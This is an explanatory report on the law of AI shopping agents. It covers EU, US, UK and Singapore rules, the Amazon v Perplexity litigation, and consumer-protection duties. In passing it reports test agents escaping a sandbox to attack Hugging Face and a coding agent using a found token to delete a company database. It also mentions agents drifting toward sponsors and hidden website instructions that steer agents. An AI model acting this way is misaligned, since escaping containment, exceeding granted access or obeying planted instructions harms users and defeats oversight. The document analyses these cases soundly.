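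The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply, and a shopping agent isn't normally high-risk anyway. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the courts, along with some commercial uses, notably assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. It doesn't cover buying running shoes or applying for a loan on someone's behalf, although it may cover the lender's software for judging the application. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the AI Act applies to agents through transparency duties and, in some cases, high-risk classification.

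Even for a high-risk agent, Article 14 would suit a shopper poorly. The Act expects the organisation using the system to appoint competent people to oversee it. A person shopping for themselves has no staff to appoint, and the Act doesn't count them as a deployer because their use is personal and non-professional.

### When the GDPR might help

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is in force and isn't limited to particular industries. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A purchase creates a debt, which is a legal effect, so Article 22 might seem to cover an agent that buys without confirmation.

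The article is hard to apply here because it was written for organisations that decide *about* someone, as when a bank's software turns down a loan, whereas a shopping agent decides *for* someone who asked it to. It is unsettled whether the provider thereby "subjects" the user to a decision. Even if it does, the article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the organisation or based on explicit consent. A user who chose "confirm nothing" on a clear screen may well have consented. The provider would still have to let that user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For the shoes, this could mean that a person at the provider reviews the €189 order, though the reviewer couldn't make the seller take the shoes back.

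Article 22 is more naturally used against the other side of the deal, such as a lender that automatically refuses the user instalment credit or a seller that blocks the user because of a risk score. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. The same rule could apply to a provider that scored its users and sent the scores to sellers, if the effect on the user was serious enough. Being unable to buy one pair of shoes probably wouldn't be serious enough.

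### Singapore starts with the organisation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework recommends that the organisation first decide which actions a human must approve. It suggests including high-stakes decisions, actions that are hard to reverse (such as payments) and behaviour that looks abnormal. Users can then add their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

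That last option closely resembles the EU's middle setting, but the two differ in who sets the minimum. Under Article 26, a consumer may remove every confirmation, and one is then required only if there is a payment or conflict on the provider's side. An organisation that followed the Singapore guidance would ask whether an unapproved payment was acceptable at all before offering the choice.

The framework also keeps responsibility with people. An organisation should divide duties among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and set out in contracts what outside developers and suppliers must do. It should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact when something goes wrong. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't determine who must pay for the shoes. Because human approval can become a formality, it advises organisations to train approvers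 and audit whether their oversight still works.

### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence comes from outside shopping, but it suggests that this worry is justified. The nearest comparison is with programmers who use AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it changes files or runs commands, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But it means that people who approve requests without reading them will usually have no problems, and so the habit forms.

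Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Visa's Jack Forestell predicted a similar shift toward automatic approval in shopping. Shoppers have less chance to step in, however, because a purchase often takes only one step, while a coding task may take hundreds.

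In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the consent dialog shown to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked like a software licence, and over half of them took less than eight seconds, too little time to read it. The researchers attributed this to years of licence agreements that had trained people to click.

The design of a warning can considerably change how often people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but 33% of Firefox's equivalent warnings. People ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. The two browsers had different users as well as different screens, so the gap can't be attributed to design alone, but the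 figures are strong evidence that people heed some warnings.

Reading the screen isn't enough if the user trusts the agent's judgement over their own. Even trained people looking carefully at something important can be misled this way. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

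If a user sets a limit of €150 and the agent proposes a purchase at €189, the user can see that the price is too high, as long as they remember the limit and check. The confirmation screen doesn't show that the agent skipped a better product at €130, and a confident line such as "best value for your needs" may discourage the user from searching for one. Confirmation should therefore be fairly good at catching purchases that break the user's instructions, but bad at catching poor choices that follow them.

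Confirmation should also work better when it is rare. Imagine 100 purchases in a year, 4 of them faulty. A user who must confirm all 100 but reads only one screen in four will catch 1 faulty purchase on average. If the agent asks about only the 20 riskiest purchases, 3 of the faulty ones are among them, and the user reads every screen, the user will catch 3. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the agent picking the right 20, but the example shows why the middle setting could protect people better than the strictest one. It also shows a drawback of paragraph 4(b). If nearly every seller pays a commission, nearly every purchase will need a confirmation, and the warning that matters won't stand out.

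### What people are willing to delegate

In 2025 the marketing company Omnisend reported that about two-thirds of the US consumers it surveyed would not let AI make purchases for them, even to get a better deal. The survey was done before ChatGPT Wallet existed, and people's answers about an unfamiliar product are weak evidence of what they will do once it is on their phone. Busch cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online shopping transactions by 2030.

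Experiments suggest that people are much more willing to delegate when they keep a little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants were paid according to how accurately they predicted students' test scores, and could rely on a statistical model or their own judgement. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with roughly three-quarters when they could make limited adjustments.

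A second experiment varied how far participants could adjust each forecast. About 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentile points, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust the forecasts at all. People evidently wanted some control but didn't much mind how little. This is slightly worrying for AI agents, because a confirmation button could persuade many more people to let an agent shop for them while doing very little to catch mistakes. A provider would have a good commercial reason to include the button whether or not it caught them.

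### Busch's case for rules, and the critics

Christoph Busch had pressed for rules on agents well before the Commission acted. He argued that a reform without specific safeguards would leave consumers vulnerable and deny legal certainty to companies building agents, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). MLex's *EU interested in automated contracting but new regulation unlikely, report shows* (2025) reports that a November 2025 forum of EU policymakers and industry groups found interest in guidance on automated contracts, but concluded that "regulatory fatigue" among member states could make legislation unlikely in the short term.

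By July 2026 Busch's main argument was about timing. He accepted that early rules might misjudge a technology whose direction is uncertain, but he thought waiting was now the greater risk. The EU had regulated the big online platforms only after their markets had consolidated, when intervention was difficult and expensive. He wanted rules in proportion to an agent's autonomy, and different treatment for agents built into marketplaces, independent agents and agents built into operating systems. The three settings reflect the idea of proportionate rules. Article 26 does less to distinguish between types of agent. It covers both shops' own assistants and independent agents, and only the conflict rule affects some more than others.

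He welcomed the result. In the comments by Busch and colleagues, he called the Act the largest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years and said that it covers buying agents where the AI Act and the Digital Services Act do not. According to Dolejš, he considers Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal and sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he is not a neutral judge. He had also asked for clear rules on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Article 26 covers what the provider must ask and disclose, not who bears that loss.

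Other academics have been more reserved. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) praised many of the ideas in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, makes a sharper criticism in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She objects that the Act leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. She criticizes Article 17, which covers addictive features such as endless scrolling and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission had considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent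 choices hard to navigate and the public's irritation became an argument against privacy law.

She left the rules on agents for separate analysis, but much of her objection carries over because Article 26 also gives people a menu. Someone eager to try a new agent may pick "confirm nothing" to get past the first screen, and few will change it later. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes a related concern in the UK, that people will hand over purchasing decisions in ways they can no longer easily scrutinise. Supporters of the proposal can fairly answer that paragraph 4(b) overrides a careless choice where the provider has a reason to exploit it, and that the Act's separate ban on deceptive design would limit how hard a provider could push the third setting.

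Other designs would require less from the user. A law could tie confirmation to the risk of the task, so that a two-year phone contract would need the user's approval but a weekly grocery order would not. It could also bar users from delegating certain legal acts to software. Finally, it could require providers to build the user's spending limit into the payment token, which would block the €189 shoes even if the user never read a screen.

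None of these would show the user whether the agent had chosen well. Under Article 26(4)(b), the user learns that the provider will earn €9.45 from the shoes, and can say no. But they still don't know whether the agent passed over a cheaper pair from a shop that pays the provider nothing, and the provider has met its duty to disclose either way.

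## Whose interests the agent must serve, and which shops must admit it

A provider that tells the user about a commission can still favour the products that earn it. A duty of loyalty would forbid this by legally requiring the provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own. A bill in the US Senate would impose something close to this duty on shopping agents. It would also require the largest platforms to admit outside agents, because even a loyal agent can't help much if the shop with the best price keeps it out. Amazon has been trying to keep such agents out for more than a year.

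### Where the provider's money comes from

Most ways of earning money from a shopping agent give the provider a reason to prefer some purchases to others. A 5% commission pays more on an expensive pair of shoes than on a cheap one, and nothing if the agent picks a shop that pays no commission. Advertisers pay to appear among the recommendations whether or not their shoes suit the user. A provider with its own shop keeps the profit when the agent chooses its goods.

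Amazon sells advertising as well as running a shop, and its advertising services brought in $47 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce. Much of that revenue depends on shoppers seeing sponsored listings, which an outside agent can skip. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon began answering some searches through Alexa for Shopping by default. The first assistant many shoppers meet therefore belongs to the company that sells the advertisements.

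Charging users a subscription removes most of this temptation. But a provider that charges a flat monthly fee still pays for computing whenever its agent checks another shop, so it saves money if the agent stops looking early.

An agent can come to favour sponsors without anyone at the provider telling it to. The provider might test two versions, keep the one that earns more, and never find out that it earns more by recommending worse shoes.

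### What a human agent owes

Someone who agrees to buy things on another person's behalf is normally a fiduciary, legally required to act for that person's benefit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* describes the duties in US law. The agent must be loyal in everything connected with the job, and so may not take a secret commission, work for the other side or exploit the client's confidential information. The agent must also follow lawful instructions, work with reasonable care and competence, pass on relevant facts and keep accounts. An agent who takes a secret commission may have to give it to the client, even if the client paid a fair price.

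That last rule would be useful when the agent is software, because it is hard to establish why a language model made a particular choice. If the provider had to give up any secret commission, the user wouldn't need to prove why the model chose as it did.

A loyal shopping agent would make the same choice whether or not a seller pays its provider. A tester could give the agent the same request twice, add a commission the second time, and see whether the choice changes. Loyal Agents is a joint project on such agents by the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

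The duty of care would require the agent to notice and mention "final sale". It would also help the user who paid $790 for a used laptop that the seller would have sold for $600. The agent opened by revealing that the user would pay up to $800, which a competent human buyer wouldn't do, so a user with a record of the conversation would have a strong claim. The claim would be much weaker if the agent had kept the limit private but bargained badly, since reasonable care doesn't guarantee the best price.

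One company's model could easily run both the user's agent and the shop's, a situation with no close human equivalent. A person ordinarily may not negotiate for both buyer and seller unless both consent. Using one model for both sides looks harmless if the two copies share no information and the company earns the same whatever they agree on, but much worse if the company takes a percentage of the price.

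Users can't count on any of these duties today, because agency law applies only if the provider agreed to act on the user's behalf, and the provider may deny this in its terms. Even where agency law applies, a user can consent to a conflict of interest if the provider reveals the material facts and deals fairly. A sentence deep in the terms of use would be poor evidence of informed consent, but few people would sue over a small purchase to prove it.

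### The AI AGENT Act's duties to users

The office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate's official record lists him as the only sponsor at introduction and shows a referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill is a proposal and has no legal force. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

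The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) divides S. 5051 into four parts: a right for users to delegate to agents, a duty on platforms to admit those agents, duties agents owe users, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. All four were in the June draft, and the firm identifies no changes to them.

A one-page summary from Warner's office promises agents with a "duty of loyalty to their user". The June draft's list of duties doesn't use that phrase, but it covers most of what the phrase means for human agents. An agent could not handle a purchase in a way that:

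- benefits the agent to the user's detriment;
- causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm;
- goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

It would also have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It could use the user's data only for the task, never for advertising or profiling. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except any the user had told it to delete. It would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent, which would owe the same duties.

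The user could not give up these protections through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". This is stricter than the law for human agents, whose clients can accept a conflict of interest.

The draft still allows commissions. In the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the draft, Warner's office says that advertising could be a source of income if it doesn't rely on tracking users, and that even affiliate links, which pay whoever referred the buyer, could be lawful if the agent hasn't put its own interests first. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

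The first prohibition covers only a benefit to the agent, which the draft defines as software, but the commission on the shoes goes to the provider. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since the clause would otherwise prohibit almost nothing, but Congress could easily add the word "provider".

Providers have a looser duty to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply. The draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form a pattern or practice. One bad pair of shoes might therefore have no consequences for the provider, but a million might lead to a very large fine, because the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. A provider that made an extra $1.95 from each of a million users would risk a fine far larger than the $1.95 million it gained.

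Users could complain to the FTC, but the guide mentions no right for them to sue. Even if the provider were fined, the laptop buyer might still be $190 worse off.

### The shoes under the US and EU proposals

Article 26(4)(b) of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require a provider with a conflict of interest to disclose it and get the user's confirmation. Under the AI AGENT Act, the test would instead be how the agent treated the user. The table compares the two acts for a user who wants running shoes for at most 150 dollars or euros and has chosen the EU's "confirm nothing" setting.

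| What the agent does | EU proposal, Article 26 | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the best pair available for 140 without asking; the provider earns 7 | Breach, because the agent had to disclose and ask | Probably no breach |
| Finds the same pair for 120 at a shop that pays no commission, but proposes the one at 140; discloses the 7 commission, and the user approves | No breach | Probably a breach, because the user pays 20 more so that the provider can earn 7 |
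| Misreads the limit and buys a pair for 189 without asking; the provider earns nothing | No breach | Probably a breach, because the purchase went against the user's directions |

The US rule protects the user much better in the second case, even if they never read the confirmation screen. But an authority can enforce the EU rule by checking a log that shows whether the agent disclosed the commission and asked. Under the US bill, the FTC would have to decide whether the user got a bad deal. That is easy when the same shoes cost 20 less elsewhere. But agents usually choose between different shoes with different delivery times and returns policies, and a 140 pair with better cushioning may be worth the extra money to someone with bad knees. A legislature could use both rules, requiring disclosure when it is hard to tell which offer is better and banning agents from knowingly picking a worse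 offer because it pays a commission.

The two proposals also differ in scope. The June draft covers personal finance services and users' financial accounts, but Article 26 leaves out financial services.

### Amazon v Perplexity

A loyal agent can compare only the shops that admit it. The leading US case on such access, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

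SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop using earlier agents on Amazon about a year before the lawsuit, then started again with Comet. Identifying the Assistant to websites as an AI agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly disguised the Assistant.

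Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The judge thought that Perplexity had probably entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under this reasoning, a user's permission might not protect an agent if the website had forbidden its access. The judge had called the case close, and her written order was short. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, recalls an earlier description of the order as "a shockingly poor effort". The order never took effect, because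 the courts suspended it during the appeal.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

The decision depended on the meaning of "accesses". The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, took "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so he treated it as a tool and asked who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back to it. He held that this alone isn't entry, and that the user enters Amazon's site with the Assistant's help.

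Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable because it kept having messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He pointed out that if Perplexity were hacking Amazon, its customers might be criminals too, for helping it.

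The California law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data. But it too applies only to a person who gains or causes the access, so the claim under it failed for the same reason.

This view of agents as tools is also why a user normally has to pay for what an agent buys. The user can send an agent to Amazon despite Amazon's objections, at least under the hacking laws, but still has to pay for the $189 shoes.

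### What the ruling leaves open

Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before the court. It doesn't settle whether a provider that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing the site. It also leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, for example if they injured someone. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, Amazon can still try to prove its case with better evidence.

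The Software & Information Industry Association complained that this left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), which described the association's brief. The Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

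A footnote in the opinion preserved Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon used those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. The next day, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

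This shifts some of the risk to users. Customers have accepted Amazon's conditions, so a customer who sends in a banned agent may be breaking a contract even if nobody has hacked anything. Amazon is unlikely to sue customers over this, but it could cancel their orders or close their accounts.

### The case for keeping agents out

Amazon's best argument is about security. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of powerful agents. An incident in July 2026 strengthened this argument. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. They weren't shopping agents, but a shop can reasonably want to know what kind of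 agent it is admitting.

Amazon had much less evidence about Comet. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon has made more specific accusations against Muse. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

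Agents can also be expensive for shops to serve. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The shop pays for the computing while the agent's provider collects the subscription fee or commission.

Amazon also argues that outside agents make shopping worse, because they bypass its personalised pages and may miss the best price or delivery option. The Ninth Circuit found this harm rather abstract, since it was unclear how far users would blame Amazon for the failings of an assistant they had chosen. Amazon's paid search listings also weaken its argument, since they too may lead shoppers away from the best option.

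Finally, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a small shop that doesn't want to deal with outside software. It is less persuasive for a marketplace that many other sellers depend on to reach customers, because those sellers may want the agent's business.

### The case for letting them in

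Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amazon does benefit from excluding outside agents. Shoppers keep seeing its advertisements, and only its own assistant can buy there. A user who wants an agent with no stake in the sale then has to shop elsewhere.

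Competition might lead shops to admit agents without a law. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* argues that excluding agents suits Amazon for now, while few people use them, but that Amazon risks losing ground to Walmart, Target and other retailers more willing to work with AI platforms. Not every rival is more open, though. Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* reports that since February 2026 eBay has banned agents that order without human review, while developing its own.

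The security and cost arguments justify conditions on outside agents, such as making them identify themselves and limiting how often they can check a price. If a platform offers its own agent, these arguments justify a complete ban on outside agents only if the platform can show that its own is safer.

### How the bill would open the largest platforms

The June draft takes roughly this approach. It would let users appoint one or more agents to act for them on any platform that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one of the previous 12 months. The agent would get access "on the same terms as a user" and no greater rights than the user. Its definition of a platform includes AI services, so ChatGPT might have to admit other companies' agents. A specialist running-gear shop with 2 million customers could still refuse all agents.

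A large platform would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could charge for unusually heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. If it connected its own agent to the platform, it would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection, so Amazon could not reserve a better one for Alexa for Shopping.

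Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used these interfaces, and the FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties to users. Certification by an independent body would create a presumption of compliance. The platform could refuse an agent if its provider wasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the user had withdrawn permission. The FTC's rules would have to make withdrawing permission easy. The platform could also refuse an agent that failed its published security standards, but it would then have to report the reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal.

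These rules wouldn't necessarily help Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill creates a separate access channel for registered agents and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and visits the site as the user. Comet works this way, so Amazon and Perplexity's dispute could continue even if the bill passed.

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press by the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, describes the interface as a portal through which users could send an agent they choose instead of the platform's. Because the standards for such a portal may not exist yet, the draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, 180 days to identify suitable open protocols or to write model standards if there are none. These would cover how an agent proves its identity,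 its registration and the limits of its authority, and how a user's withdrawal of permission takes effect in real time. But platforms would have to give competitors complete documentation of their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the standards were due. Congress could easily change the order of the deadlines, but it can't be sure that workable standards will be ready in six months.

Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's deal binds the user or who bears the loss from an unauthorised one. Under the June draft, the FTC would set up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents. But the guide describes the group's task as preventing harm to businesses and the government, and leaves out the users whose agents made the mistakes.

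## Misleading and manipulative conduct by sellers and agent providers

The AI AGENT Act and Article 26 are only proposals, but general consumer law already forbids businesses to mislead or manipulate their customers, whatever technology they use. Authorities could apply long-standing rules if the provider had advertised a shopping agent that "never exceeds your limit" and the agent then paid $189, or if the shop's own sales agent had falsely told a human shopper that only one pair was left. They would find it harder to act against a shop that hid an instruction on its website for visiting agents to pick the $189 pair, because the rules are written for cases where a business misleads a person.

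### The legal tests

Under the main EU law in force, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to cause that consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The directive also bans aggressive practices, such as harassment, and, more generally, conduct that falls below professional standards and distorts consumers' decisions. It bans some practices, including fake reviews, without requiring proof that they affected anyone's decision.

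A business can break these rules by accident. In a 2015 case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a single customer wrong information about a billing period was a misleading practice, even if the company had not meant to mislead anyone. A court would probably take the same view of a chatbot that invented a returns policy.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses similar tests. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it and can decide without going to court that a business has broken the law. In its guidance of 9 March, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA warns that businesses could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and might have to compensate consumers. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under the 18-month-old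 regime and has imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026.

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair, even if it deceives no one, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

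The FTC's penalties are weaker than the CMA's. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's most common way of winning refunds in court. Individuals can't sue under the Act, although many states have similar laws that let them.

### Providers that misdescribe their agents

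The FTC has acted against exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An agent provider that promised "the best price, every time" without testing that claim could face the same complaint.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, a joint paper of 31 March 2026, the DRCF similarly warned that false or misleading statements about what a system can do may breach consumer protection law. The paper is meant to encourage debate and is not a statement of policy, but the four regulators agreed that AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes.

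The paper also points to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which sets minimum standards for services and digital content and bans unfair contract terms. Under the Act, what a business tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when signing up. A provider's claim that its agent "never exceeds your limit" could therefore be a binding promise. A British user whose agent paid £189 despite a £150 limit could claim against the provider for breach of contract, and a disclaimer in the terms of use might not protect the provider.

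Misleading by omission is probably more common than outright falsehood. Amazon blocks many agents, so a provider that advertises "the best deal online" may be describing a search that left out the largest shop. The CMA's guidance discusses a similar case, in which a comparison service uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals. The guidance says the business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, what data it used, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

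EU law has comparable rules for search results. Businesses must disclose the main factors that determine a ranking, and they may not hide that a seller paid for a higher place. Busch thinks that the EU's transparency rules for rankings probably extend to agents' recommendations, because their wording doesn't depend on the technology. But these rules suit a list on a screen. If an agent buys the top-ranked shoes without showing the user the list, the provider has nowhere to put the label "sponsored". Busch suggests shifting the focus of the law from the purchase to the setup of the agent, which would at least give users the information while they are still looking.

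The CMA has already dealt with a large provider this way. Meta told the authority several weeks in advance that it planned to launch its Muse assistant in the UK, and it changed its terms after the two had talked. On launch day, 24 November, the CMA (2026) said the changes made the terms fairer, but it did not say what they were. It expects providers to present their agents in a way that matches how they work in practice. It also expects the terms to match the marketing, with no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A provider that advertised a trustworthy personal shopper while its terms made the user responsible for every mistake would have trouble meeting that standard.

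The Muse case shows what a regulator can achieve under general law without a formal decision, but the outcome depended on Meta giving notice. A small provider could launch an agent without the CMA hearing of it until customers complained.

### Sellers' agents that mislead people

A shop can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a similar result under different law. In the US, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

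Brinsa, a commentator on AI, expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the agent's instructions, gave it its powers and controlled the evidence. He describes an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent at the software company PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. Calling the agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to do that. Similarly, if a sales agent invents discounts, someone decided that it could discuss prices without checking them against the real ones.

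The CMA's guidance gives businesses a fairly practical set of instructions. They should:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
- set the agent up to respect customers' legal rights, and test it before deployment;
- have people regularly check what it does;
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

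A large shop can't rely on employees to catch a sales agent's false claims. If an agent has 100,000 conversations a week and falsely says in 1 out of every 1,000 that stock is running out, it misleads 100 shoppers a week. An employee who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations has only about an 18% chance of seeing one of those claims. A shop of that size would need software to compare what the agent says with the actual stock.

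Bargaining can tempt sellers to mislead buyers in ways that a fixed price doesn't. Suppose a sales agent says "other shops charge €220 for these" when they charge €160. The EU directive bans this statement outright if the trader intended to get the consumer to buy on worse terms than the market offers. If a language model produced the statement without anyone at the shop wanting it to, an authority could rely on the ordinary ban on false information, which doesn't require intent.

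It is less clear whether bluffing is unlawful. Human sellers often say "that's the lowest I can go" when it isn't, and many buyers half expect it. A court may be less tolerant of an agent that makes the same claim to thousands of people, chosen because their purchase history suggests they will believe it. The CMA's research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), says that an agent is likely to be unlawful if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

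Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duty also protects sellers. If a user's agent messages someone selling a used laptop, that person should learn that they are haggling with software. But the duty covers only dealings with people, so it wouldn't have made Perplexity's Comet identify itself to Amazon's website, and it doesn't apply when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent deal only with each other.

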